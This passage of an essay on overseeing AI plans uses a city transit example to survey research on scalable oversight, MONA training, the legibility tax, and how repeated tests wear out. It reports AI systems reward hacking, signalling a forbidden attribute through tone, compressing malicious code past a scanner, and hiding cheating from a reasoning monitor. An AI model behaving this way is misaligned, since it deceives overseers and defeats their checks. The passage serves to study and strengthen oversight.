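Christiano and the commenter came closest to agreeing on track records. Christiano granted that overseers sometimes expect an action to work because similar actions have worked before, and that they can't do without this reasoning. The commenter pointed out that people who make their own decisions face the same danger when they reason this way. For example, someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks may stumble on a measure that silences the detector without stopping the attacks, and use it again because it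 seemed to work.

The commenter is right that AI isn't the only source of this danger, but training searches far more widely than a person would. An overseer therefore needs to know which results such a search could fake.

### Four replies

One reply is to strengthen the overseer with other AI systems, as in iterated amplification. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled a chain in which each system oversees a stronger one. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and less often for larger gaps. Elo ratings come from chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player scores about ten points out of eleven. These are model calculations, but they suggest that amplification can't make up for every gap in capability.

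Another reply is to break the reasons for a plan into separate claims. A plan may look opaque as a whole but depend on twenty claims, eighteen of which the overseer can understand. The other two might be statistical regularities, such as an unexplained time saving at certain interchanges. The overseer can test these on records the AI has never seen, without knowing why they hold. The office then has to take less on trust, although some plans may not divide so neatly.

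The overseer can also limit the approval. The planner might approve the new gaps on two lines, for six months, while all nine old routes keep running. Approval would lapse if conditions left the range the tests covered. The city gives up part of the benefit for a while, but it doesn't have to understand what the plan would do to the rest of the network.

Finally, the overseer can accept a plan based on its results when they come quickly and are hard to fake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems with well-specified goals, as in Go, found strategies that experts had missed. When the goal only roughly matched what people wanted, the same inventiveness produced reward hacking. Waits timed by people standing at the stops are a fairly safe measure, unlike the average recorded trip.

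### What requiring understanding has cost so far

Plans that people find easy to accept may not be the best ones. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) describes robot plans that come closer to what a person expects but may no longer be optimal. Recent studies measure this loss in a few settings.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, is the closest to Christiano's dispute. It rewards each step an AI takes according to how useful an overseer expects that step to be, and never according to what happens later. The AI therefore has no incentive to learn long plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

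In one experiment, an AI wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training on results taught it to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. In another experiment, the researchers built loan data in which nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and told the AI to ignore nationality. Ordinary training led it to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without that information.

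In these experiments, the reward lost under MONA came from cheating, so the results can't show how many good but puzzling strategies would also be lost. Farquhar and colleagues expect some to be, such as "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

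Farquhar and colleagues also found that cheating returned when approval depended on simulated outcomes instead of the overseer's own expectations, which is a reason not to accept results too freely. Explanations don't solve the problem either. They note that letting the AI argue for a step before the overseer rates it can make cheating within that step more likely.

A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), measured this loss with an imperfect overseer, using a toy task in which an AI can earn extra reward by blocking a camera. With ideal approval, the AI did the intended task 99.9% of the time. In the best run with approval from a trained classifier, it never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so most of the gap may reflect unfinished training.

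Requiring answers that a weaker system can check has also reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee report that this loss, called the legibility tax, was 20 percentage points in the original experiments, from 80% of answers right to 60%. In their own, smaller experiment, a model trained only to be correct got 57.0% right, and one trained to be both correct and checkable got 22.3%. When a separate translator rewrote the first model's solutions, 56.9% were right, so the tax almost disappeared. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they suggest that the 22.3% may be low partly because that model couldn't reason before writing its solution.

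*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) provides further evidence for separating the text that helps a model from the text that people read. The researchers trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text. Training on DeepSeek R1's raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but readers rated those traces the hardest to follow. An office that reads a separate explanation avoids this conflict but must check that the explanation is faithful.

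A simple solution can be nearly as good as the best one. For choosing which customers to target, *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) compared a neural network with a three-clause rule that a manager can read. The rule earned an expected $2.80 per person, 23 cents (about 8%) less than the network.

The measured loss in performance ranges from almost nothing to more than half. None of these studies had people approve real plans with and without a requirement to understand them, and they don't show that oversight based on understanding must perform worse than training on results. An office can estimate its own loss by asking the AI for two plans, the best one it can produce and the best one the staff can test, and comparing their forecasts.

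### When no test can be passed

Wrong forecasts lower the chance that the plan is sound, but if the city has no past cases to forecast, the test can't be run and the chance stays near its starting value of 80%. The office should then record the plan as unverified and compare the 80% with what the decision requires. An 80% chance is enough if the possible loss is less than four times the gain, but it is too low for selling the depot.

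If it is too little, a weaker plan that the staff can test may be the better choice. Suppose the opaque plan saves riders four minutes if it is sound and delays them by six if it isn't. With an 80% chance of being sound, its expected saving is two minutes. A simpler plan with a 97% chance of being sound saves riders two and a half minutes if it is and delays them by one minute if it isn't, so its expected saving is about 2.4 minutes.

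Delaying or rejecting the plan can also do harm. If the present network is about to fail because the city can't replace its drivers, keeping it may be riskier than changing it, and the overseer should measure the plan's gains and losses against that failure. The city can then choose the version of the plan that is easiest to undo.

In training, developers should leave unverified items out instead of scoring them as failures. A low score would teach the AI to avoid good plans that are hard to explain. Leaving them out still favours plans that people can test, but it doesn't punish the others.

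### How repeated use wears the tests out

Overseers who take the same test many times learn to recognize its items. If an auditor reuses 20 planted errors and a planner who normally misses half of them comes to recognize five, the measured false acceptance rate falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though the planner is no better at finding new errors. Auditors should retire planted errors once staff have discussed them, draw new ones from the log of real failures, and change who writes them. Practice can also produce real improvement, which auditors can detect by testing with new errors of a different kind.

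Using a test as a training reward does more damage. An AI rewarded for passing hint tests could learn to mention every suggestion in the request, whether or not it mattered. Rewarding plans that staff can rebuild would favour arguments from beliefs the staff already hold, including the half-the-gap rule. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AI that sends malicious code and, after training against a scanner, learns to compress the code so the scanner misses it.

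Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found that a model trained to evade a checker that read its reasoning learned to hide its cheating from that checker. A separate round of training then made the reasoning more informative about the output and restored part of the checker's ability to detect the cheating. That round used no feedback from any checker, so it didn't show the model which one to evade.

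Keeping a test out of the reward protects it only partly, because developers still select for passing it if they train ten versions of a model and release the one that does best on that test. To guard against this, an auditor can hold back some cases until developers have chosen a version, and use them only on the released one.
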